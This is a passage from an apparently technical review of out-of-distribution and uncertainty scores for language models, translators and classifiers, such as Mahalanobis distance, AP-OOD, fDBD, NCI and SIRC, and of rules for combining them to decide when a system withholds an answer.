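The input relative distance barely correlated with summary quality within any single dataset, but its correlation over all four was 0.336. This is possible because the datasets differed in average quality, with ratings averaging 70% of the maximum for XSum, 62% for CNN/DailyMail, 45% for Reddit stories and 38% for dialogues. A score that only identifies an input's source will therefore rank many good summaries above bad ones, but it would not help a system that receives only BBC articles.

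The output relative distance did better because it also correlated with quality within the Reddit stories and the dialogues. The logistic regression had the lowest correlation with quality over all four datasets, even though it was the best OOD detector in most of the tests on outputs. A detector that treats all unfamiliar texts as equally unfamiliar misses the difference between CNN articles, which the model summarized fairly well, and dialogues, which it summarized badly.

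The rank-sum replaces each score with its percentile rank and adds the two ranks. Perplexity contributes most within the training domain and distance contributes most across domains, so the sum did better over all the data than either score alone. It also beat the score from a separate model that checked whether the article supported the summary. That model's score had a correlation of 0.381 over all four datasets, but it was the best of these scores within XSum, at 0.337.

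In translation, the rank-sum using the input distance correlated better with BLEURT than perplexity did over all datasets (0.361 versus 0.286). It correlated worse than perplexity within text from the Koran (0.161 versus 0.222) and within text about information technology (0.154 versus 0.225).

### One Gaussian or several clusters

Darrin and colleagues argue that a single Gaussian is a poor fit for the hidden states of a text generator. When they plotted translation models' encoder states in two dimensions, the states formed several clusters, and the overall average lay away from them. For a classifier, fitting one average per class avoids much of this problem, but a translation model has no classes.

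Suppose half of the reference points are at −5 and half are at 5, so their mean is 0 and their variance is 25. A new point at 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, the lowest possible, even though it is 5 units from every reference point. A new point at 5 has a Mahalanobis distance of 1, even though it coincides with half of the reference data. Nearest-neighbour distance is 5 for the first point and 0 for the second, so it correctly ranks the first as farther from the reference data.

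The plots show that such clusters exist but don't measure how many errors they cause. Ren and colleagues' results show that a single Gaussian can work well despite these clusters, at least when the shift is large.

RAINPROOF, Darrin and colleagues' own detector, uses next-token probabilities instead of hidden states. One version averages all the probability distributions that the model computes while writing an output, which gives a single distribution p̄(x) for the input x. It does the same for every text in a reference set S, then finds the closest match:

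a(x) = min over p in S of D_α(p ‖ p̄(x))

This is a nearest-neighbour score with k = 1. D_α is the Rényi divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, and α controls how much weight unlikely tokens get. A second version compares each next-token distribution with a uniform one, so it needs no reference texts.

The table gives AUROC with OOD inputs as the positives, followed by the change in average BLEU after the detector removed the inputs it flagged. BLEU scores how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation, from 0 to 100. Each threshold was meant to remove about 20% of the familiar inputs.

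| Detector | New language: AUROC | New language: BLEU | New subject: AUROC | New subject: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.92 | +5.2 | 0.78 | −0.7 |
| RAINPROOF, with reference texts | 0.88 | +5.5 | 0.86 | +0.1 |
| RAINPROOF, without reference texts | 0.95 | +11.5 | 0.85 | +1.9 |
| Likelihood of the output | 0.78 | +9.6 | 0.73 | +4.7 |

When the subject changed, filtering by Mahalanobis distance removed 63% of the OOD inputs, but the remaining OOD translations were no better on average than before filtering. Output likelihood had the lowest AUROC but improved BLEU the most. Its advantage in BLEU may be partly due to extra training, because Darrin and colleagues fine-tuned the translation model further for that baseline.

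### What averaging hides

Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) point out in *AP-OOD* that averaging a text's hidden states into one vector can erase the difference between familiar and unfamiliar texts. In their toy example, every text has two tokens. A familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while an unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

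AP-OOD starts from the fact that the squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum over directions w₁, w₂, …, with one term for each:

D(z̄) = Σⱼ (wⱼᵀz̄ − wⱼᵀμ)²

Here z̄ is the average of the hidden states z of the text's tokens. AP-OOD replaces it with a weighted average that differs for each direction w. The weights are a softmax of β · wᵀz across the tokens, so tokens whose hidden states point in the direction w count for more. If β is 0, all tokens count equally and the formula can reproduce the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

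With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the two tokens of a familiar text have wᵀz values of 2 and −2. Their weights are 0.982 and 0.018, so the weighted average is 1.93. Pooling all the familiar texts gives the same value, so a familiar text has a distance of 0. Both tokens of an OOD text have a value of 0, so its squared distance is 1.93², or 3.7.

AP-OOD learns its directions from the training data by making the distances of familiar texts small. Setting every direction to zero would do this without learning anything, so the training objective also penalises short vectors.

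Hofmann and colleagues repeated Ren and colleagues' summarization test. For CNN/DailyMail inputs, AP-OOD had an AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.690 for the Mahalanobis distance. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar articles, the Mahalanobis distance also accepted 92% of the CNN/DailyMail articles, while AP-OOD accepted 13%. The gain was much smaller in translation, where AP-OOD on outputs had an average AUROC of 0.774 over eight datasets, compared with 0.723 for perplexity. The researchers trained AP-OOD without outliers in these tests, but they used a sample of background text to choose its settings.

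Their baselines also show that some of the earlier figures are fragile. The AUROC of the output Mahalanobis distance on CNN/DailyMail fell from 0.944 in the first study to 0.627 in the second. One possible reason is that Ren and colleagues fitted the Gaussian to human-written summaries, while the newer procedure uses states from the model's own summaries. Nearest-neighbour distance on inputs fell from 0.887 to 0.543. The output relative distance changed less, from 0.958 to 0.934.

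If background text is available for training, a simple method may be enough. With 10,000 background examples, logistic regression on the averaged input states had a mean AUROC of 0.997 over the four summarization datasets, compared with 0.999 for AP-OOD. None of these tests measured the quality of the summaries.

### Distance in decoder-only models

Most current general-purpose language models have only a decoder, which reads the prompt and writes the answer with the same stack of layers. Each token's state in a decoder reflects only the text up to that token, whereas in an encoder it can reflect the whole input. An average of a decoder's states over the prompt therefore includes many that were computed before the model had read the question.

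Ren and colleagues expected their method to work with decoders too, but the evidence for the simple version, the Mahalanobis distance, is weak. Hofmann and colleagues tested it on Pythia-160M, a small decoder trained on a large mixed collection of text called the Pile. They tried to detect 4chan posts, company reports, articles on long Covid, clinical notes and tweets. The Mahalanobis distance had a mean AUROC of 0.678, compared with 0.776 for the perplexity of the input text and 0.867 for AP-OOD. On 4chan posts, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.353, well below chance.

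Darrin and colleagues found a similar result with BLOOMZ, a multilingual model not specifically trained on German. When they asked it to translate into English, the Mahalanobis distance separated German inputs from those in familiar languages with an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.92 for their small, specialised translation models. RAINPROOF with reference texts reached 0.71 on BLOOMZ.

Predicting wrong answers this way was harder still, as the near-zero prediction-rejection ratios (PRR) for the Mahalanobis distance in Vashurin and colleagues' benchmark showed.

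### Distance from correct answers

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, changed the reference set, the tokens and the layers. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, two open decoder-only models. Their method has four steps:

1. **Collect correct answers.** The model answers a set of training questions, and the program keeps the tokens of the answers that match the reference. For datasets with longer answers, it keeps those with an AlignScore above 0.3.
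2. **Fit a Gaussian at every layer.** Each Gaussian describes the hidden states of the tokens kept in the first step. The relative version also fits a background Gaussian at every layer, using tokens from answers to a broader set of prompts.
3. **Score each token, then average.** The program measures the distance of every token in a new answer and averages these distances, which gives one score per layer.
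4. **Combine the layers.** A linear regression, trained on separate answers of known quality, turns the layer scores into one prediction. It uses ten combinations of the scores, because scores from neighbouring layers are highly correlated. The regression can also take the probability of the whole answer as an input.

Averaging the distances of individual tokens gives a different result from averaging the tokens first and then measuring the distance. If two tokens are at 3 and −3 and the reference data have mean 0 and variance 1, the tokens' average has a distance of 0, but each token has a squared distance of 9. Scoring tokens one at a time would also solve AP-OOD's toy example. The noise there is small, so a typical familiar token has a squared distance of about 1 and a typical OOD token about 200.

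When Vazhentsev and colleagues averaged the hidden states before scoring them, PRR was close to zero or negative on most datasets, whichever layer they used. Scoring tokens separately was better on every dataset except SAMSum, where the two methods had similar results. Middle layers usually gave the best results, but for Gemma the last layer was best on SAMSum and on multiple-choice exams (MMLU). Restricting the reference set to good answers raised PRR by 0.2 to 0.3 on medical questions and TruthfulQA.

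The table gives PRR for Llama, using the relative version of the distance. SciQ contains science questions and GSM8k school mathematics.

| Score | TruthfulQA | SciQ | MMLU | TriviaQA | GSM8k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.277 | 0.582 | 0.405 | 0.687 | 0.380 |
| Token distances | 0.251 | 0.542 | 0.504 | 0.394 | 0.606 |
| Both | 0.353 | 0.542 | 0.816 | 0.702 | 0.642 |
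| Both, fitted on other datasets | 0.122 | 0.598 | 0.681 | not tested | not tested |

Distance alone did better than answer probability on mathematics and multiple-choice exams but much worse on trivia. Combining the two did at least as well as distance alone on every dataset in the table, although answer probability alone was better than the combination on SciQ. The method also helped detect individual false claims in text by Mistral 7B, where token distances had an AUROC of 0.647, CCP had 0.716, and a combination of the two had 0.750.

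For the last row, the researchers fitted the method on 400 examples from each dataset except the one being tested. On TruthfulQA, PRR fell from 0.353 to 0.122, well below the PRR of answer probability alone. A different way of combining distance with answer probability was more robust, with a PRR of 0.283 on TruthfulQA and 0.770 on MMLU. It had the best average rank in this test, but its lead over answer probability was small on most datasets other than MMLU.

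### Choosing the reference set, layer and tokens

Measuring distance from the pretraining corpus is rarely practical for a general-purpose model. For catching wrong answers, there is better evidence for using correct answers to the same kind of question as the reference data, such as replies that a shop's employees have marked as right.

A covariance matrix has no inverse if it is computed from too few vectors. For this reason, Hofmann and colleagues tested the relative distance only with at least 1,024 background texts. If a hidden state has 4,096 numbers, more than 4,096 vectors are needed. That means more than 4,096 replies if each reply is averaged into one vector, but a little over 200 replies of 20 tokens each could be enough if every token supplies its own vector. In Vazhentsev and colleagues' tests, 200 to 500 training examples did nearly as well as several thousand on most datasets.

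The shop should start with the middle layers and check them on held-out replies, or use a regression to combine all the layers. It should score each token of the answer separately, then average the scores. The extra computation is small. Vazhentsev and colleagues' combined methods added 5% to 8% to the time needed to generate an answer, while methods that sampled several answers added 315% to 700%.

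These recommendations come mainly from tests of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers did not test larger ones. There is even less evidence for using distance to flag unfamiliar questions before a general-purpose model answers them. AP-OOD's positive result with a decoder comes from a model with only 160 million parameters, and it still accepted 88% of the 4chan posts when set to accept 95% of familiar text.

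## Out-of-distribution scores applied to each next-token choice

Distance methods need a set of reference texts, and their results depend heavily on the choice of texts. Some OOD scores for image classifiers avoid most of this problem by comparing a hidden state with the classifier's own weights. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) adapted two of these scores to language models and used them to predict wrong answers.

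They could do this because a language model's last layer is a linear classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. It computes the logit of token c as

ℓ_c = w_c · z + b_c

where z is the hidden state at the top layer, w_c is a weight vector that the model has learned for that token, and b_c is a constant called the bias. An image classifier's last layer has the same form, but with thousands of classes at most instead of a hundred thousand tokens or more. A program can therefore compute a classifier's OOD score each time the model writes a token, then average the scores over the whole answer.

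### Alignment with the chosen token

NCI, short for Neural Collapse Inspired, comes from Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*. Neural collapse is a pattern that appears when a classifier trains for a long time. After one subtracts the average μ of all the training features, the features of each class point in nearly the same direction as that class's weight vector. OOD images play no part in training, so their features should align less closely with any weight vector. The score uses the class with the highest logit, written ĉ:

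s_NCI(z) = cos(w_ĉ, z − μ) · ‖w_ĉ‖ = w_ĉ · (z − μ) / ‖z − μ‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, and a high score means high confidence. The original detector adds a term for the size of the features, which the language-model version drops.

If μ and the biases are all zero, NCI is the top logit divided by the length of the hidden state z. Suppose z has length 10 and the top two logits are 12 and 11, so the odds between the two tokens are e¹, or about 2.7 to 1. Doubling z doubles both logits and raises the odds to e², or about 7.4 to 1, but NCI stays at 1.2. NCI is therefore unaffected by confidence that comes only from a longer hidden state.

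### Distance to the rival tokens

The other score, fDBD, measures how far the hidden state would have to move before the model preferred a different token. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, estimate the distance from z to the boundary with a rival class c as

D(z, c) = (ℓ_ĉ − ℓ_c) / ‖w_ĉ − w_c‖

This is the distance to the points where ĉ and c have equal logits. The true distance to the decision boundary between them can be longer, because a third class may have a higher logit than both at the closest of these points. The estimate is exact for the nearest boundary.

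Suppose the top token's logit is 0.8 higher than a rival's. The softmax odds between them are e^0.8, or about 2.2 to 1, regardless of their weight vectors. The distance is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2.0 if the weight vectors differ by a vector of length 0.4, but 0.8 / 1.6 = 0.5 if that length is 1.6. When two weight vectors are similar, moving z changes both logits by similar amounts, so z has to move farther to close the gap. fDBD therefore reflects information about the weights that the two tokens' probabilities do not.

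The full score averages these distances over k rivals and divides by the distance from z to the training average:

s_fDBD(z) = (1/k) · Σ_c D(z, c) / ‖z − μ‖

Liu and Qin added the division because features far from the average tend to be far from the boundaries too, whether or not the image is familiar. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, fDBD separated familiar images from four OOD datasets with a mean AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.901 for the softmax probability. Computing fDBD took no measurable extra time.

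### Adapting the scores to language models

Both formulas use μ, the average feature over the training data, which is rarely practical to compute for a large language model. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues replace μ with the point where the logits are closest to equal, which they compute from the weights and biases alone. They argue that in a well-trained classifier, the average feature should be close to this point, where the classifier is most uncertain.

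The last layer of Llama-3.2-3B has no biases, so all the logits are equal when z is zero. The stand-in for μ is therefore zero, and the adaptation amounts to skipping the subtraction. This still worked better than estimating μ from data on CSQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. NCI had an AUROC of 0.661 with the stand-in and 0.628 with an average computed from CSQA's training questions. Failures are the positive class here and below.

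Vocabulary size also matters for fDBD, because most tokens are never plausible continuations. The distance to a rare symbol in the middle of an English sentence is always large and adds little information. Liu and colleagues therefore keep only the k rivals with the highest logits. On CSQA, the AUROC was 0.686 with the runner-up alone, 0.692 with 1,000 rivals and 0.682 with the whole vocabulary. The exact value of k hardly matters, since changing it by 20% moved the AUROC by less than 0.002 on three datasets, but the researchers used questions with known answers to choose its order of magnitude.

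Both scores refer to the token with the highest logit, but random sampling may select a different one. In practice, this mismatch made little difference. Over five runs at each of four temperatures (settings that control how random the sampling is), fDBD's mean AUROC stayed between 0.682 and 0.693, and perplexity's between 0.621 and 0.635. Computing NCI for the sampled token instead of the top token gave almost the same results. The researchers suggest that after an unlikely token, the model soon reaches states in which it is uncertain, so the average score recovers.

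### How well the scores predict wrong answers

The main tests used CSQA, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and AQuA (multiple-choice algebra problems). The models wrote a few sentences of working before each answer. The table gives fDBD's results with the whole vocabulary, so k did not have to be chosen. The baseline columns show the best of several methods, and the methods that use one answer include perplexity.

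| Model and dataset | Perplexity | Best baseline, one answer | Best baseline, three samples | NCI | fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, CSQA | 0.632 | 0.660 | 0.642 | 0.661 | 0.682 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 0.696 | 0.739 | 0.743 | 0.763 | 0.756 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AQuA | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.715 | 0.744 | 0.758 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, CSQA | 0.619 | 0.680 | 0.606 | 0.716 | 0.715 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K | 0.715 | 0.755 | 0.762 | 0.758 | 0.772 |
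| Qwen-2.5-7B, AQuA | 0.717 | 0.742 | 0.726 | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Qwen-3-32B, CSQA | 0.584 | 0.594 | not tested | 0.645 | 0.657 |
| Qwen-3-32B, GSM8K | 0.769 | 0.769 | not tested | 0.758 | 0.806 |
| Qwen-3-32B, AQuA | 0.539 | 0.582 | not tested | 0.603 | 0.654 |

fDBD beat the best baseline in every row, by between 0.01 and 0.07. NCI lost twice on GSM8K, once to a sampling method and once to perplexity. On CSQA with Llama, choosing k raised fDBD to 0.692, compared with 0.660 for the maximum softmax probability, which was the strongest baseline there. The gain over perplexity, 0.06, is almost twice as large, so the choice of baseline has a big effect on how impressive the result looks.

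Some of the individual gains are uncertain. AQuA has only 254 questions, so an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of at least 0.03. Comparing two scores on the same answers removes some of that noise. Consistency across models is better evidence than any single result, and fDBD also beat the one-answer baselines on Mistral 7B and on four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

However, the baselines were not always strong. The maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 in five of the tests with Qwen models. That would happen if every answer received the same score, perhaps because the largest probability rounded to 1.

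The sampling methods compared only three answers per question, while studies of semantic entropy often use ten. Liu and colleagues tried more samples only with SelfCheckGPT, which looks for contradictions between answers, and only on AQuA. Its AUROC barely rose, from 0.660 with three samples to 0.665 with ten. A more serious omission is that they didn't include agreement on the final answer as a baseline. All three datasets have answers that are a single letter or number, so a program could ignore the working and count how many samples reach the same result. Del and colleagues found that this worked fairly well on mathematics with eight samples.

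Like length-normalized probability, fDBD averages over the whole answer, so it can miss an isolated weak point. Very short answers are also a problem because they have few tokens to average. Liu and colleagues say that fDBD's advantage can shrink on datasets such as TriviaQA, where answers are often only a few tokens long, but they give no figures for this.

The scores add about 2% to the time per token, from 31.9 to 32.7 milliseconds for fDBD. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025), which adapts a different OOD procedure, avoids hidden-layer scores on the grounds that they require too much computation or are even infeasible in large models, but NCI and fDBD use only the top layer. They do require access to the model's hidden states and output weights.

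There seems to be no independent replication yet. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) uses modified versions of both scores at intermediate layers to guide a model's reasoning during generation.

### Unfamiliar inputs or narrow margins

Liu and colleagues say their results support treating hallucination detection as OOD detection. They point out that a classifier shown an image from an unknown class still has to name one of its known classes, much as a language model may make up an answer. They argue that both problems amount to measuring the model's uncertainty.

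The analogy is limited because a language model can answer an unfamiliar question correctly. The experiments used only one label, whether the answer was wrong, and did not test whether low scores went with unfamiliar questions. All CSQA questions come from the same source, so a difference between datasets can't explain why the scores separated right answers from wrong ones there.

The adaptations also removed most of what connected the scores to a reference distribution. With Llama, the training average became zero, and comparing the chosen token with the runner-up alone gave fDBD nearly all of its accuracy. The remaining score is a margin, the gap between those two tokens, rescaled by the weights and the hidden state. Li and colleagues object that scores like this measure doubt between known classes instead of unfamiliarity, but that doubt may be the right thing to measure when predicting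 wrong answers.

Margins have also predicted failures outside language models. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) proposed two margin-based scores for ordinary classifiers and reported that they beat many other scores that need no extra training. NCI fits this account less well because it doesn't use the competing tokens, although it also measures how clearly the hidden state points to one token.

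The energy score shows that an OOD score can be poor at predicting wrong answers. It is the logarithm of the sum of exp(ℓ) over all the classes, and a higher score is taken to mean a more familiar input. Logits of 5, 3 and 1 give a score of 5.14. A three-way tie at 5 gives 6.10, so the tie counts as more familiar even though the model gives all three classes the same probability. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) averaged the energy score over the tokens of each answer and found that it did worse than perplexity in all twelve combinations of three models and four question-answering datasets. With LLaMA-7B, its AUROC on conversational questions was 0.517, compared with 0.641 for perplexity.

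The evidence therefore favours the narrower conclusion that some margin-like scores from OOD research carry over to language models, but it doesn't show that wrong answers are a kind of OOD input. Testing fDBD on unfamiliar questions that the model answers correctly would help to settle this, because fDBD should be low there if it tracks familiarity and high if it tracks correctness. Comparing fDBD with the plain logit gap between the top two tokens would also help, by measuring how much the rescaling adds.

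### Clipping extreme values

*INSIDE* also borrowed a technique from *ReAct* (2021), which improved OOD detection in classifiers by capping the values in the next-to-last layer, usually at a percentile measured on familiar data. Very large values in that layer can make a network overconfident. Chen and colleagues observed many extreme values in LLaMA-7B as well, and suspected that these values lead the model to give the same false answer in every sample. Methods based on disagreement between samples can't detect such errors.

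Their version, feature clipping, limits each value at both ends:

FC(h) = min(max(h, h_min), h_max)

The program keeps the values from 3,000 recent tokens and sets limits that exclude the highest and lowest 0.2%. It therefore compares each token with recent ones, while *ReAct* uses data known to be familiar. The model then generates its samples with the clipped values, which should make its answers vary more when it is unsure.

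Clipping consistently raised AUROC for three sampling methods on two models and two datasets, but only by 0.006 to 0.018. These figures cover all errors together, so they don't show whether clipping caught the repeated errors it was meant to detect.

One of the three methods was EigenScore, which Chen and colleagues introduced in the same paper. It takes a middle-layer hidden state from each of K sampled answers and measures how much they vary:

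E = (1/K) · Σᵢ log λᵢ

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the K × K covariance matrix of the answers' hidden states, with 0.001 added to each. They are large when the answers differ in meaning. In one example, LLaMA-7B was asked repeatedly which team had won the most Stanley Cups, and it always named the Detroit Red Wings, although the right answer is the Montreal Canadiens. One eigenvalue was 5.24 and the other nine were 0.001, so with base-10 logarithms the score was (0.72 − 27) / 10 = −2.63. A question that the model answered correctly every time had the same score.

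*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that EigenScore's original results were too favourable. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers instead of ROUGE-L, EigenScore's mean AUROC across three question-answering datasets fell from 0.763 to 0.686 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.817 to 0.656 on Mistral 7B. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, semantic entropy scored higher than EigenScore on both models, at 0.760 and 0.712.

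EigenScore also had a correlation of 0.83 with answer length on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral. When the prompt included example answers, the average length of Mistral's samples predicted errors slightly better than EigenScore (AUROC 0.713 versus 0.694). The study did not test clipping separately. The evaluation of NCI and fDBD avoids the problem with ROUGE-L on the three reasoning datasets, where a program checks the final letter or number, but Liu and colleagues did not compare these scores with answer length either.

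## Combining several scores into one decision

Confidence scores miss errors that a model makes confidently, and OOD scores miss errors on familiar questions. Using both might catch more errors than either alone, but the system then needs a rule for combining the two scores into one decision. The best rule depends on whether answering an unfamiliar question counts as an error in itself.

### When every accepted OOD input is an error

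Suppose a classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, and some of its inputs belong to none of them. Any answer to one of these OOD inputs is wrong. The designer sets three costs:

- a, for answering a familiar input wrongly;
- b, for answering an OOD input at all;
- c, for withholding the answer to a familiar input, whether or not the answer was right.

Withholding the answer to an OOD input costs nothing. Let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be the probability densities of an input x under the familiar and the OOD distribution. If x is familiar, the likeliest class is wrong with probability 1 − max P(y|x). Answering x therefore adds

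a · p_in(x) · (1 − max P(y|x)) + b · p_out(x)

to the total cost, while withholding adds c · p_in(x). The system should withhold whenever answering costs more. Dividing both sides by p_in(x) gives the rule:

withhold if a · (1 − max P(y|x)) + b · p_out(x)/p_in(x) > c

The weights a, b and c also have to reflect how common each kind of input is. If 10% of inputs are OOD, b is 0.1 times the penalty for answering an OOD input, and a and c are 0.9 times their respective penalties for a familiar input.

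The rule amounts to a confidence threshold that rises as inputs become less familiar. With a = 0.7, b = 0.1 and c = 0.2, it works out as follows:

| p_out(x)/p_in(x) | Lowest class probability at which the system answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.86 |
| 1.5 | 0.93 |
| Above 2 | Never answers |

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, proved that this rule is optimal. They write the costs a, b and c as 1 − c_in − c_out, c_out and c_in, which add up to 1. This doesn't restrict the rule, because multiplying all three costs by the same number doesn't change any decision. Setting b to 0 gives Chow's rule, which withholds when the probability of error exceeds c/a. Setting a to 0 gives pure OOD detection, which withholds when the density ratio exceeds c/b.

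Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, derived a rule of the same form from a different objective. They minimise a weighted sum of the selective risk on familiar inputs and the share of OOD inputs accepted, while requiring that at least a set share of familiar inputs be accepted. The best strategy adds the probability of error to a multiple of the density ratio and compares the sum with a threshold.

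A system that uses only a confidence threshold can answer when an input probably belongs to none of its training classes and abstain when it probably belongs to one. Take a classifier trained only on cats and dogs, and a photograph that shows a fox with probability 0.80, a dog with 0.19 and a cat with 0.01. The classifier can divide its probability only between cats and dogs, so it gives "dog" 0.19/0.20, or 0.95. A second photograph shows a dog with probability 0.55, a cat with 0.40 and a fox with 0.05, so the classifier gives "dog" 0.55/0.95, or 0.58. With a threshold of 0.8, the system would answer for the first photograph and abstain on the second. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that any fixed confidence threshold leads to different decisions from the best rule on some distributions of this kind.

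### Estimating the density ratio

Nobody knows the true density ratio, so Narasimhan and colleagues also propose a "plug-in" version of the rule. It estimates max P(y|x) with the softmax probability and p_in(x)/p_out(x) with an existing OOD score. Because the rule adds the two scores, their scales matter as well as their rankings of inputs. For example, an OOD score twice as large as the true p_in(x)/p_out(x) would halve the penalty for unfamiliarity.

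In their tests on ImageNet photographs, the plug-in rule's performance depended strongly on which OOD score it used. Half of the test images were OOD, and the penalty for accepting one was three times the penalty for misclassifying a familiar image. One score, the residual, measured how much of an image's feature vector lay outside the main directions in which familiar images vary. With this score, the plug-in rule beat the plain softmax probability on five of eight OOD datasets. With a score based on the size of the feature vector, it did worse than softmax on all eight.

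Franc and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from familiar data is guaranteed to come close to the best rule for every possible OOD distribution.

Both papers suggest recording the inputs that a system receives in use, without labelling them. A second classifier then learns to tell these from the training inputs, which gives an estimate of the ratio m(x) = p_live(x)/p_in(x). If a share π of the live inputs is OOD, then

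p_out(x)/p_in(x) = (m(x) − 1 + π) / π

With π = 0.1 and m(x) = 1.2, the ratio is 3. To estimate π, Narasimhan and colleagues use inputs that are certainly familiar. For these inputs, p_out(x) is 0, so m(x) should equal 1 − π.

This version had the lowest cost in five of seven tests when the recorded OOD images came from the same dataset as the test images, but in only three of ten when they came from a different dataset. The shop could use this method for a change that already appears in its traffic, such as questions in Catalan, but it might not help with changes that arrive later.

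### When only correctness matters

A language model can answer an unfamiliar question correctly, so penalizing every OOD answer may be a mistake. Suppose instead that a wrong answer has a loss of 1, whether or not the question is OOD, and that withholding any answer has a loss of ε. Chow's rule then applies again, and the system should withhold an answer when the probability that it is wrong exceeds ε.

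An OOD score can still help to estimate the probability. If q is the probability that the question is OOD, given all the scores, then

P(wrong) = (1 − q) · e_in + q · e_out

where e_in and e_out are the probabilities of error if the question is familiar and if it is OOD. When e_out is 1, this rule becomes the weighted sum above, with a = 1 − π, b = π(1 − ε) and c = ε(1 − π). When e_in and e_out are equal, q drops out and even a perfect OOD detector adds nothing. If the model does better on the OOD inputs, as Ren and colleagues' translation model did on legal text, a high q is a reason to answer.

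The example of 1,000 questions can show the difference. Suppose a confidence score divides the familiar and unfamiliar questions like this:

| Questions | Number | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, high confidence | 700 | 20 | 2.9% |
| Familiar, low confidence | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Unfamiliar, high confidence | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Unfamiliar, low confidence | 100 | 70 | 70% |

With ε = 0.2, the system should answer the questions in both high-confidence groups. The total loss is then 70, with 30 from wrong answers and 40 from the 200 withheld answers. Withholding answers to the unfamiliar high-confidence group as well would raise the loss to 80. The model is wrong more often on unfamiliar questions at both confidence levels, but the difference doesn't change which questions the system should answer.

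Suppose 30 of the 100 answers in the unfamiliar high-confidence group are wrong. Their error rate is above 20%, so the system should withhold the whole group, and it needs the OOD score to identify which answers belong to it. A team can check whether the OOD score is needed by comparing the error rates of familiar and unfamiliar questions with the same confidence.

If the shop still wants a person to handle every question about medicines, it can keep b as a penalty for answering questions outside the assistant's permitted scope.

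### Adjusting softmax confidence with a second score

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, introduced a method called SIRC, short for Softmax Information Retaining Combination. It starts from a softmax-based confidence score and lowers it for inputs that a second score marks as unusual. If s is the softmax probability and z is the number of standard deviations by which the second score is above its average on familiar data, their recommended settings give

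C = −(1 − s) · [1 + exp(−(z + 3))]

A higher C means more confidence. For an average familiar input, z is 0 and the bracket is 1.05, so C is almost the same as confidence alone. For an unusual input with z = −5, the bracket is 8.4. If that input has a softmax probability of 0.98, its C is −0.168, slightly below the −0.157 of an average familiar input with a probability of 0.85.

Many OOD scores improve OOD detection but let through more misclassified familiar images, a drawback Xia and Bouganis wanted to avoid. The table shows their results for a network trained on 200 ImageNet classes. They set every threshold to accept 95% of the familiar images that the network classified correctly, so lower figures are better.

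| Score | Misclassified familiar images accepted | OOD images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 52.1% | 43.3% |
| Softmax entropy | 54.1% | 38.2% |
| Energy | 69.8% | 35.3% |
| Residual | 96.5% | 79.0% |
| SIRC, from entropy and residual | 54.0% | 30.1% |

The residual score was poor on its own, but adding it to entropy lowered the acceptance rate for OOD images by eight percentage points without raising the rate for misclassified images. SIRC also worked well when the second score failed. The residual score rated colonoscopy images, which are OOD, as more familiar than most ImageNet photographs, but SIRC accepted only 0.6 percentage points more of them than entropy alone. ViM, which adds the residual score to energy, accepted 30 percentage points more of them than energy alone.

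The multiplication that protects SIRC from a bad second score also prevents it from rejecting an input when s is exactly 1. C is then 0 however unusual the input is, whereas the weighted sum can still reject it. Franc and colleagues show that SIRC is therefore not optimal, even if its two inputs are the true probability of error and the true density ratio. When the scores are imperfect, protection from a bad second score may matter more than optimality.

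The choice between methods also depends on the inputs the system receives. When errors on familiar images made up most of the total penalty, the plain softmax probability was best. SIRC did better as OOD images became more common or were penalized more heavily. Xia and Bouganis count every accepted OOD image as an error, but note that question answering on unfamiliar domains is a different problem because questions there can still have valid answers.

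### Two thresholds

Another option, used in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, is to set separate thresholds for the OOD score and the confidence score, and to answer only if both scores pass. A very good value on one score then cannot make up for a value just below the threshold on the other, as it could in a weighted sum.

The paper proposes two measures for such systems, and both count every accepted OOD input as an error. The first, DS-F1 (short for "double scoring" F1), combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are familiar and correctly classified. Recall is the share of all familiar inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly.

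DS-F1 = the highest value of 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) over all pairs of thresholds

In the table of 1,000 questions, answering only the familiar high-confidence group gives a precision of 680/700, a recall of 680/800 and an F1 of 0.91. A confidence threshold alone accepts both high-confidence groups and has an F1 of 0.85. But DS-F1 counts the 90 right answers to unfamiliar questions as errors. If they counted as right, and recall covered all 1,000 questions, the confidence threshold would score higher, at 0.86 compared with 0.80. DS-F1 therefore suits a classifier with fixed classes better than a general-purpose language model.

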